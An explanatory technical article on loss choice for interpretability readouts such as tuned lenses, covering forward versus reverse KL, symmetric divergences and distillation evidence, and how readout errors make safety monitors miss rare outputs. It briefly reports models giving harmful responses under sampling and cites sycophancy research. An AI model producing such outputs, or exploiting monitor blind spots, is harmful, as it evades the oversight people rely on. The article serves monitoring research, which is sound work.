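# Choosing the loss for interpretability readouts: forward KL, reverse KL, top-k and task-specific objectives

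## What interpretability readouts are and what they are trained to match

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them repeatedly to predict the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers, called activations, have no labels. An interpretability readout is a small model that translates activations into something a person can inspect, such as a ranked list of words, a handful of active concepts, or a yes-or-no verdict on one property. Researchers use readouts to study how a model arrives at its answers and to monitor models for signs of trouble. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both the methods and their use in monitoring.

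Most readouts are trained to minimize a loss, a formula that compares the readout's output with its target and returns a single number measuring the mismatch. An optimizer adjusts the readout's parameters to make the average loss over a large body of text as small as possible. Two losses can both be zero for a perfect readout and still rank imperfect readouts differently. Since real readouts are imperfect, the choice of loss affects which mistakes they make, and those mistakes carry over to any safety monitor that relies on them. This is most concerning for outputs that the model rarely produces, because a readout can get them badly wrong and still have a low average loss.

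### From text to a probability distribution

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test much of their interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some other models have more than 250,000. The language model then replaces each token with a vector, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2.

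That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with layers interacting by reading from it and writing to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They expand the vector into a wider one, apply a nonlinear function, and project the result back to the original width.

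After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which yields positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the model's final next-token distribution, written P from here on. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every token has some probability in every context.

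### Four kinds of readout

The simplest readout, known as the logit lens, requires no training. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a full probability distribution for each layer. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", the top candidate was "oreceptor" at some early layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. In another test, the prompt explained one meaning of "plasma" and then began a second sentence with the same wording. GPT-2 correctly repeated "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens's output only at the very last layers.

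Vectors from the middle of the network often don't encode information in the same way as vectors at the end, though the logit lens assumes they do. Later lenses therefore apply a translator, a learned matrix and offset, before the unembedding. One example is the tuned lens from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). The translator is trained to make the lens's distribution, Q, match P. This training needs no labels, because the model supplies P for any text. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that one trained lens can therefore serve many different analyses. They fitted 482 lenses to a single 70-billion-parameter model.

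A probe is a narrower readout. It is a classifier, often a single linear function, that takes an activation and returns the probability of one property, such as a statement being false or a word being a noun. It is trained to match a label on each example, so each new property needs new labelled data. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but Barez and colleagues warn that it does not show that the model uses it.

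Sparse autoencoders start from the hypothesis that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, with each direction standing for one concept. An encoder converts the activation h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the features that remain. The standard loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second charges for feature strength, which pushes most features to zero. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. A transcoder has nearly the same design and loss, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output. Its features therefore describe what the layer does to a vector, where a sparse autoencoder's describe what a vector contains.

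| Readout | Reads | Produces | Training target | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens with a translator | An activation | A distribution over the vocabulary | The model's final distribution P | KL divergence |
| Probe | An activation | The probability of one property | A label | Cross-entropy |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A few active features and a rebuilt activation | The same activation | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty |
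| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | A few active features and a predicted output | The layer's true output | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty |

Readouts are trained to match one of three kinds of target: the model's final distribution P, an internal vector, or a human label. Training a lens to match P does not train it to report information that has no bearing on the next token. Squared error on an internal vector depends on the size of the deviation, not on whether the deviation would change the model's output. Some researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders on an output loss, which measures the change in the final distribution, instead of an activation loss, which measures error on the vector itself. Human labels cover only properties that someone thought to look for.

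### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Lens training needs a measure of how far Q is from P, and the usual one comes from information theory. In a simple example with a three-token vocabulary, the model follows "The soup was" with "hot" at a probability of 0.70, "cold" at 0.25 and "poisoned" at 0.05. A lens on a middle layer gives the same tokens 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001.

The surprise of a token with probability p is −ln p, in units called nats. A certain token has a surprise of zero, and "poisoned" at 0.05 has a surprise of 3.00 nats. The entropy of P is the average surprise of tokens drawn from P and scored with P's own probabilities:

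H(P) = −Σ P(v) ln P(v) = 0.746 nats.

Cross-entropy also draws the tokens from P, but scores them with the lens's probabilities:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(v) ln Q(v) = 0.897 nats.

The difference, 0.151 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of Q from P. It is the extra surprise that comes from using Q where P is true, and it can also be written as an average log-ratio:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)].

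The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because the target's entropy H(P) does not depend on the readout, minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing this KL. The two are equal for a probe whose labels are certain, since a target that puts all its probability on one answer has zero entropy.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward KL, D(P‖Q), averages over tokens drawn from the target, while the reverse KL, D(Q‖P), averages over tokens drawn from the readout.

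| Token | P | Q | Contribution to D(P‖Q) | Contribution to D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.299 | −0.045 | +0.054 |
| poisoned | 0.05 | 0.001 | +0.196 | −0.004 |
| Total | | | 0.151 | 0.050 |

The lens's forward KL is therefore three times its reverse KL. The difference comes from "poisoned", to which the lens assigns a probability fifty times too low.

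Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text and compared the logit lens's averages with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between these averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, or roughly 2.8 to 3.5 nats. The same comparison between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model gave 0.0068 bits. So the logit lens systematically favors some tokens over others, which is a large part of the reason to train a translator.

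### When the choice of loss matters

Imagine a readout flexible enough to produce any distribution in any context, with all the information it needs and unlimited training data. Forward KL is smallest when Q equals P, and so is reverse KL. So is the squared difference between the probabilities. All of these losses lead to the same readout, and choosing among them would matter only for the speed and cost of training. (A loss that ignores part of the vocabulary is an exception, since many different readouts can then share the best score.)

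If the readout's design forces it to give "cold" and "poisoned" equal probability, it can no longer match 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the two losses lead to different fits. Minimizing forward KL gives 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, while minimizing reverse KL gives about 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12. These fits overstate "poisoned" by factors of 3 and about 2.4, even though each is the best this readout can achieve under its loss.

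Statisticians know this from forecasting. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, discuss fitting a distribution by matching the average of the data and the average of their squares. A normal distribution has two adjustable parameters and can match both, so the relative weights the loss gives the two errors don't affect the result. A Poisson distribution has only one parameter and generally cannot match both, so the result depends on the weights. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that when every candidate model is wrong, choosing the divergence is an important and partly subjective step of the analysis.

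The consequences for rare events can be large. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained a range of models to forecast UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks that generate whole distributions. With standard losses, none of them gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds, not even the more flexible ones. Adding a penalty for errors in the extremes helped, but made forecasts for ordinary weather worse. The study tested only weather models, so it does not measure the size of the effect in a lens or a probe. But it shows that a model can have a good average score and still give poor probabilities for the events people most want to know about.

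Interpretability readouts appear to be restricted in this sense. Pettyjohn and colleagues varied the rank of the translator on the smallest GPT-2, which is the number of independent directions in which the translator can alter an activation. The KL between the model's final distribution and the lens's, averaged over twelve layers, was 0.799 at rank 8, 0.600 at rank 64 and 0.543 for an unrestricted matrix. Some of the remaining KL may be due to short training, since every run stopped after 1,000 steps. But the mismatch fell as rank increased, and it was largest at the early layers even with the unrestricted matrix.

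A lens is limited both by its capacity and by the information in the activation it reads. An early activation may lack information that later attention layers bring in from other positions. If "plasma" reaches the final position only through a late attention layer, no lens on an earlier layer at that position can decode it, whatever the lens's capacity. If two contexts have the same activation at layer 5 but lead to different predictions, a lens at layer 5 must produce the same output for both. The loss determines how that output compromises between the two predictions.

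### Two senses of "rare"

A safety monitor usually checks for something like a watch list of tokens or labelled behaviors. Most entries will be rare in a well-behaved model. Alignment training is meant to make them rare, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as pushing undesirable responses toward the tails of the output distribution. But "rare" can describe two different situations that are easy to confuse.

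In one of them, the context is ordinary and the output is improbable. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models without trying to jailbreak them. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response when the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query means one a day on average at a million queries a day, and a 63 percent chance of at least one on any given day.

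In the other situation, the output is probable or even certain in a particular context, but that context rarely occurs. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), study this case using a model that always emits its most probable token, so the input fully determines the output. They want to estimate the share of inputs for which the model emits a given token. Ordinary sampling helps little when that share is tiny, because a test on a few thousand inputs will almost always find no such input, whether the true share is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

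A token's overall frequency is its average probability over all contexts. A frequency of one in a million might mean a probability of one in a million in every context, or near certainty in one context out of every million. Real failures can mix the two. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a target behavior, and forecasts how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises.

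A readout can miss an improbable token in an ordinary context, or it can miss a behavior that is nearly certain in a very unusual context. Whether it captures the improbable token depends on how much weight the loss gives that token compared with the thousands of others in the vocabulary. In the unusual context, the token is the most probable one, so nearly any loss would penalize the error there. Training may still not correct it, because the context makes up a millionth of the training average or is missing from the training text altogether.

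## Forward and reverse KL: which errors each direction punishes

At each training step, the gradient of the loss determines how far and in which direction each of the lens's logits moves. Forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the lens matches the target distribution, but their gradients are very different along the way. They differ most for tokens to which the lens wrongly assigns almost no probability, and these errors are the most harmful for a monitor that looks for specific tokens.

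### The push on a single token

Let z(v) be the logit that the lens gives token v, and let p(v) and q(v) be the token's probabilities under P and Q. Raising z(v) slightly raises ln q(v) at a rate of 1 − q(v), and lowers the log-probability of every other token at a rate of q(v). Forward KL depends on the lens only through −Σ p(u) ln q(u), so its gradient is

∂D(P‖Q)/∂z(v) = −p(v)[1 − q(v)] + [1 − p(v)]q(v) = q(v) − p(v).

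Reverse KL contains Q twice, once as the weights of the average and once inside the logarithm. The changes inside the logarithm cancel, because the probabilities must keep summing to one. The changes in the weights do not cancel: q(v) grows at a rate of q(v)[1 − q(v)], and every other q(u) shrinks at a rate of q(u)q(v). Adding up their effects gives

∂D(Q‖P)/∂z(v) = q(v)[ln(q(v)/p(v)) − D(Q‖P)].

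In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) use both formulas to study distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Training a lens is a kind of distillation, with the full model as the teacher.

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the token's logit. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the lens gives it 0.00000001, while the rest of the lens's distribution is nearly right. Forward KL pushes the logit up with a strength of about 0.001. Under reverse KL, the log-ratio is large, at −11.5, but it is multiplied by q(v), which shrinks the push to about 0.0000001. If the two probabilities are swapped, the lens overestimates the token's probability, and reverse KL has the stronger push.

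| Error | p(v) | q(v) | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed token | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | up, 0.001 | up, 0.0000001 |
| False alarm | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | down, 0.001 | down, 0.0115 |

Plain gradient descent on the missed token's logit, with a step size of 1, would take about 11,500 steps under forward KL to raise the token to half its correct probability, and nearly 10 million under reverse KL. Either loss would eventually raise the token that far, but a real training run stops long before that.

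The earlier soup example shows how strongly each loss pushes on each token. The model gave "hot", "cold" and "poisoned" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the lens gave them 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. Forward KL doesn't push on "hot", but it pushes "cold" down by 0.049 and "poisoned" up by 0.049. Reverse KL pushes "cold" down by 0.039, "hot" up by 0.035 and "poisoned" up by 0.004, so most of its upward push goes to "hot", whose probability is already correct.

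These pushes act on logits, and a translator's weights affect thousands of logits at once, so a neglected token can rise because a related token does. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale gradients, which can partly offset weak ones. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach similar caveats to their analysis, but they also measured the effect on realistic distributions. They took 74,653 next-token distributions saved from training runs and shifted the student's probability toward its most likely token while holding the target fixed. Forward KL strongly corrected the overconfident student, while reverse KL barely corrected it. Once the student was almost certain, the forward KL gradient had grown to 2.4 times its original size and the reverse KL gradient had fallen to 1.7 percent of its original size.

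### One activation, many contexts

The gradients describe how a readout learns. We can also ask what it converges to when it can't match every target. Suppose many contexts share one activation, so the lens must give them all the same output distribution Q, and Q can be any distribution.

Under forward KL, the best Q is the arithmetic mean of the targets, which gives each token its average probability over the contexts. Nguyen and colleagues prove this by splitting the average loss into two parts. The first is the mutual information between the context and the next token, which measures how much the contexts' predictions differ and does not depend on Q. The second is the KL divergence of Q from the mean distribution, which is zero when Q equals the mean.

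Under reverse KL, the best Q is the normalized geometric mean. It averages the logarithms of each token's probabilities, exponentiates the result, and rescales everything to sum to one:

Q(v) = exp(average of ln P(v)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that a token's geometric mean is large only if every target gives the token a non-negligible probability. One context with a near-zero probability can pull the whole average down.

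If a token has a probability of 0.2 in one context out of 100 and 0.000001 in the other 99, the arithmetic mean of its probabilities is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.002. The geometric mean is exp(0.01 ln 0.2 + 0.99 ln 0.000001), or about 0.0000011. Rescaling barely changes the geometric mean if the contexts agree on the other tokens.

| Context | True probability | Lens trained with forward KL | Lens trained with reverse KL |
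|---|---|---|---|
| The unusual one | 0.2 | 0.002 (100 times too low) | 0.0000011 (about 177,000 times too low) |
| Each of the other 99 | 0.000001 | 0.002 (2,000 times too high) | 0.0000011 (13 percent too high) |

Neither lens can tell the unusual context from the others, because the activation doesn't distinguish them. But a monitor using the forward KL lens with an alarm threshold of 0.001 would flag all 100 contexts, one correctly and 99 wrongly, and a follow-up check could then sort them out. The same monitor would flag nothing if it used the reverse KL lens. The forward KL lens also gives the correct overall frequency for the token, because its output equals the average of the true probabilities.

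In practice, two contexts rarely produce exactly the same activation. But a translator with limited capacity has to treat many similar activations alike, so approximately the same averaging should occur. The strength of this effect in a real lens has to be measured.

### What "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" leave out

Researchers usually describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. The standard example fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL places it on one.

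The picture only partly fits a lens, because a lens can produce any number of peaks. Suppose two equally common contexts share an activation. One gives "hot", "cold" and "poisoned" probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Minimizing forward KL gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Minimizing reverse KL gives about 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048, which keeps both peaks and makes "poisoned" nearly five times as likely as it is in either context. This happens because reverse KL uses the geometric mean of each token's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The means for "hot" and "cold" are low because each token is unlikely in one of the contexts, so rescaling raises all three values, including the one for "poisoned". Reverse KL here favors agreement between contexts, which isn't always the same as a peak.

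The term "mode-covering" can also overstate what forward KL does. Forward KL pushes an underestimated token up by at most its target probability, so a token with a target of 0.000001 never gets an upward push of more than 0.000001. A lens can therefore badly underestimate thousands of such tokens with little effect on its training. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) warns that forward KL may also ignore overestimates of improbable tokens. The gradient does push these tokens down, but only by the absolute size of the excess, so an estimate of 0.000001 for a target of 0.00000001 gets very little correction even though it is a hundredfold error.

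Reverse KL has advantages for some uses. In the example with 100 contexts, its reading was nearly right in 99 of them. Someone who uses a lens to see what a model is probably about to write may prefer a short list of tokens that reliably fit the activation over a blend of everything that might follow. An automated monitor that checks millions of tokens a day may also need to keep false alarms rare. The last example shows that reverse KL doesn't always reduce false alarms, but its gradient does strongly discourage confident errors on tokens to which the model gives almost no probability.

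Reverse KL also has a reputation for producing sharper distributions, which put more probability on the leading tokens. This can happen when the lens can't match its target exactly. In the constrained soup example, reverse KL gave "hot" a probability of 0.76 instead of the correct 0.70.

A loss can also sharpen the student's distribution by design. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits reverse KL into a term that fits the teacher and a term that rewards high student entropy. Weighting these terms by λ and 1 − λ, respectively, makes the best student distribution proportional to the teacher's p(v) raised to the power λ/(1 − λ). Equal weights give an exponent of 1, which is ordinary reverse KL. An exponent of 2 turns teacher probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005.

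Their method sets λ separately for each prediction, raising it as the teacher becomes more certain. When the largest GPT-2 was distilled into the smallest, the method raised the average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, on five instruction-following benchmarks from 18.09 with ordinary reverse KL to 21.59. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, their formula gives the soup distribution an exponent of about 13.5, so the ideal student would assign "poisoned" a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That may do no harm in a chatbot, where the aim is a good answer, but in a monitor it would erase an output that the model produces one time in twenty.

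### Evidence from distillation

No published study appears to have compared forward and reverse KL for training the same lens. The closest evidence comes from language model distillation, where several recent studies varied only the KL direction.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared forward and reverse KL using a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested both on a 3-billion-parameter model learning recent news facts and how to use software tools. Piskorz and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with two learning rates and three random seeds per setting. Dhakal and colleagues included both directions among the baselines for their method, using the same GPT-2 models and benchmarks as Li and colleagues.

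| Study | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distillation Scaling Laws* | Cross-entropy on text, in nats (lower is better) | 2.42 | 2.70 |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Accuracy on new facts | 38.00% | 11.00% |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Accuracy on tool use | 66.30% | 55.67% |
| Piskorz and colleagues | Mean accuracy on three reasoning tasks, range over settings | 71–73% | 35–72% |
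| Dhakal and colleagues | Average ROUGE-L, smallest GPT-2 | 17.20 | 17.56 |

Forward KL wins most of these comparisons, but they aren't equally informative. The first row favors it because cross-entropy on text is very close to what forward KL minimizes when the teacher predicts text well. The result on new facts is more informative. The model didn't know the facts before training, so the correct tokens presumably started with very low probabilities, where the reverse KL gradient is weakest. The gap was much smaller on tool use, where the model already had 34 percent accuracy.

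The results of Piskorz and colleagues suggest that reverse KL is more fragile than forward KL. Its best setting nearly matched forward KL, but its accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate and on the source of the training text, with better results on text generated by the student than by the teacher. It also got considerably worse when the researchers stopped capping the size of the gradients. They attribute this to the formulas, which keep the forward KL gradient for each logit between −1 and 1 but let the reverse KL gradient grow without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero.

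They also looked at how much of the teacher's range the student had picked up. When trained on student text, forward-KL and reverse-KL students were about equally accurate on a single attempt at an arithmetic puzzle. With ten attempts, the forward-KL students solved significantly more puzzles, which suggests that they had preserved more alternative solutions. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other combinations of loss and text switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers suspect that the teacher still gave English a reasonable probability after an English beginning, so the student could keep reverse KL low without learning to answer in Spanish. They present this as a possible benefit, since it keeps unwanted habits from spreading.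 It is less welcome in a readout, which may need to report those habits.

The choice of direction can also depend on the quality of the target. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold specific knowledge by imitating a teacher instructed to refuse. When the teacher's tendency to refuse lasted throughout an answer, either direction worked. When it faded after the first few tokens, forward KL did better.

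Other results favor reverse KL. It had the highest accuracy on a harder mathematics benchmark in the study by Piskorz and colleagues, although they ran each setting only once. In *DistillLens*, it did slightly better than forward KL for all three student models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that it also worked better as the penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this is probably because forward KL kept more randomness than was useful for mathematics.

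Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, wanted the opposite. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning gradually eliminated improbable words such as "wait" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning. They chose forward KL for their penalty because it rises sharply when the probability of one of these tokens approaches zero. Both papers therefore report that forward KL has much the same effect on improbable tokens, but they differ on whether that effect helps the task.

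### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss treats P and Q alike, which might seem to avoid the choice of direction. There are two common ones. Jeffreys divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

Jeffreys divergence raises the probability of a missed token much more strongly than JSD does. If the target probability is 0.001 and the student's is 0.00000001, Jeffreys pushes the token up with a strength of about 0.001, because it includes the full forward KL gradient. The JSD gradient is multiplied by q(v), like that of reverse KL, and its push is only about 0.00000005, which is even weaker than reverse KL's. Dhakal and colleagues show that JSD's penalty for underestimating a token also levels off as the student's probability approaches zero. In measurements by Nguyen and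 colleagues, the JSD gradient fell to 3.5 percent of its original size as the student became overconfident, much as the reverse KL gradient did.

*DistillLens* is closer to interpretability than the other distillation studies because it applies a symmetric loss to lens outputs. Dhakal and colleagues ran the logit lens on the middle layers of both teacher and student, and trained the student to match the teacher's lens distributions. With the smallest GPT-2 as the student, average ROUGE-L was 21.12 with JSD and 20.88 with Jeffreys divergence. Matching the activations directly with squared error gave 20.38, and an earlier method based on one-directional KL gave 17.94.

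The comparison with the earlier method doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, since that method also differs in what it matches. When Dhakal and colleagues compared losses on the final layer alone, all scored between 17.20 and 17.64, so most of the improvement seems to come from using the middle layers at all. *DistillLens* trains the student and leaves the lens as it is, so its results provide little evidence about how to train a lens.

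### How far this carries over to a lens

A lens produces its distribution through a softmax, as a student does, so it has the same logit gradients. The weakness of reverse KL may especially affect an untrained lens. Translators commonly start out as the plain logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues showed systematically favors some tokens over others. Reverse KL would do little to raise the probabilities of tokens that the lens initially underestimates by a large factor.

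The benchmark results carry over less well to lenses. A student model generates whole answers, so its early mistakes affect what it writes later, while a lens makes one prediction at a time on text it didn't generate. Much of the debate about distillation concerns whether the student should train on its own text, which a lens doesn't have. A lens's situation is closest to training on fixed text, where Piskorz and colleagues found forward KL more reliable. But their students were full language models whose parameters were all trainable, while a translator is a single affine map.

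Most importantly, none of these benchmarks measures whether a student assigns the right probability to a rare token. A draft model, for example, can work very well and still be useless for spotting rare outputs. It is a small network that guesses a large model's next tokens so that the large model can check several at once and save time. The share of guesses that the large model accepts is the overlap between the two models' distributions, Σ min(p(v), q(v)), so missing a token with a probability of 0.001 lowers that share by at most 0.001. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) argues that reverse KL is better than forward KL for raising this share, and that a loss based directly on the overlap is better still. Even so, draft models in vLLM, a widely used package for running language models, train with forward KL by default, according to its *Loss Functions* documentation.

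Some theory favors reverse KL for small readouts. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) studies a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels through a new output layer on its internal representation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its weak teacher when trained with reverse KL. The proof doesn't extend directly to forward KL. However, the result concerns unreliable labels, where ignoring some of the teacher's output can help. A lens's target is the model's own output, which is correct by definition, so the lens gains nothing by ignoring parts of it.

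Forward KL is the safer default for a lens that has to reveal improbable outputs. The main support for this comes from the gradients and the averaging result. The distillation studies are consistent with it but don't test it.

### Which direction did the code compute?

Published lenses are harder to compare because notation for KL divergence varies. Piskorz and colleagues list the student first for both directions, so readers need the full formulas to tell which is which. A tutorial for mlxterp, an interpretability library, writes the tuned lens loss with the model's distribution first, which is forward KL.

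In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) propose a new kind of layer for language models and use a variant of the tuned lens to see how it affects predictions inside the network. Instead of a translator, they trained a new normalization and unembedding for each layer. Their formula is D(lens‖model), which is reverse KL. Elsewhere they describe the aim as minimizing the KL to the model's final output, which fits either direction, so the formula may reflect what the code did or may just be loose notation. The direction also matters for reading their plot of the KL at every layer, because KL values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same direction.

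In PyTorch, kl_div(input, target) computes D(target‖input), which reverses the argument order of the standard mathematical notation (see the warning in the *KLDivLoss* documentation). Passing the lens's log-probabilities first and the model's probabilities second therefore gives forward KL, and swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL. A separate distillation loss in PyTorch's documentation also takes the student's logits first and computes forward KL. Swapping the distributions by mistake produces no error message, and the loss still falls toward zero as the lens improves, so the training curve may look normal.

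By default, the function also divides the total by the number of entries in the whole table of probabilities, which with GPT-2's vocabulary makes the loss 50,257 times smaller than the average KL per prediction. This changes the balance between the KL and any other penalty in the loss, but not the direction of the KL. The "batchmean" option divides only by the size of the first dimension, which gives the correct average if each row of the table is one prediction.

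You can check which direction an implementation computes by running it on the soup distributions, with 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 as the model's output and 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001 as the lens's. The loss, summed without averaging, is 0.151 for forward KL and 0.050 for reverse KL.

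## Lenses trained to predict the model's final output

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens with forward KL in 2023, and researchers still use their method. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses it to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Critics of the tuned lens have objected more to its target, the model's final output, than to the direction of the KL, because a lens that predicts that output well may show little of the model's intermediate computation.

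### How the tuned lens works

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the model's final logits depend on the activation h at a given layer plus everything that later layers add:

logits = W · norm(h + later updates),

where norm is the model's final normalization and W is its unembedding. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that these updates may be far from zero on average, in which case the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it normally handles. They therefore replaced the zero with a learned offset b.

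They also added a learned matrix A, because different layers can represent the same information along different directions. In Pythia 12B, the statistical structure of the activations drifted steadily from layer to layer, even after the researchers removed two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison. With both changes, the lens's distribution is

Q = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)).

Each layer has its own translator, which consists of A and b. Training adjusts only the translator and leaves the normalization and the unembedding frozen. In the largest GPT-2, a translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while a new unembedding would have 80 million per layer. In experiments, training a new unembedding took many more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

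The loss is D(P‖Q) averaged over positions in ordinary text, taken from the model's own pretraining validation set where possible. A starts as the identity matrix, so the lens is initially the plain logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, with 262,144 tokens per step, about 66 million in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and decays linearly, and the size of each gradient is capped. A machine with eight GPUs can train lenses for every layer of a model in under an hour. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every position for every lens takes up much of the memory, so Pettyjohn and colleagues developed approximations of the KL that need less memory.

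### The model's prediction or the actual next token

A lens could instead learn from the token that actually comes next in the text. This is called a hard label because it puts all the probability on one answer, while a full distribution such as P is called a soft label.

If the model predicted text perfectly, soft and hard labels would lead to the same ideal lens, but soft labels would still make training less noisy. When a token has a probability of 0.001, it has a small effect on the soft-label loss every time, but it is the hard-label target only about once in a thousand times.

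The two ideal lenses differ when the model's predictions don't match the text. Suppose the model gives "poisoned" a probability of 0.05 after "The soup was", but the word follows that phrase only 0.1% of the time in the training text. A lens trained on hard labels would learn a probability of 0.001, which hides an unusual tendency of the model that a safety monitor should detect.

A lens trained on hard labels can also learn to use information in an activation that improves the prediction but that later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues chose soft labels to avoid this, because using such information doesn't help a lens match P.

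*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests this concern. The researchers gave six open models long sequences of symbols from artificial random processes, for which they could calculate the true next-symbol probabilities. They trained lenses to match these probabilities instead of the model's output. At most layers, the lenses predicted the next symbol better than the model did. Lenses trained on shuffled or random targets did much worse, so the activations did contain the extra information. The researchers warn that a lens trained this way may reveal mechanisms that the model doesn't use.

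The researchers also trained ordinary tuned lenses on the same sequences. At early and middle layers, these lenses too came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did, although their training never used those probabilities. The researchers interpret this as the model reaching a nearly optimal prediction early and then moving away from it in later layers, perhaps because of tendencies learned from ordinary text. Forward KL may also contribute, because it makes a lens with limited capacity average the model's outputs over similar contexts. If those outputs scatter around the true probabilities, their average will be closer to the truth than a typical output.

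### How well it predicted the output

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half of the layers. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise at the actual next token) than the logit lens in all the model families they tested. Its results also varied less between independently trained models.

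The tuned lens also had a much smaller bias in average token frequencies than the logit lens, whose bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Such bias can mislead anyone who reads a lens's outputs from layer to layer as a developing prediction. If a lens always underestimates a token's probability in the middle layers, the later rise looks like a change in the model's prediction even when the later layers have added no new information.

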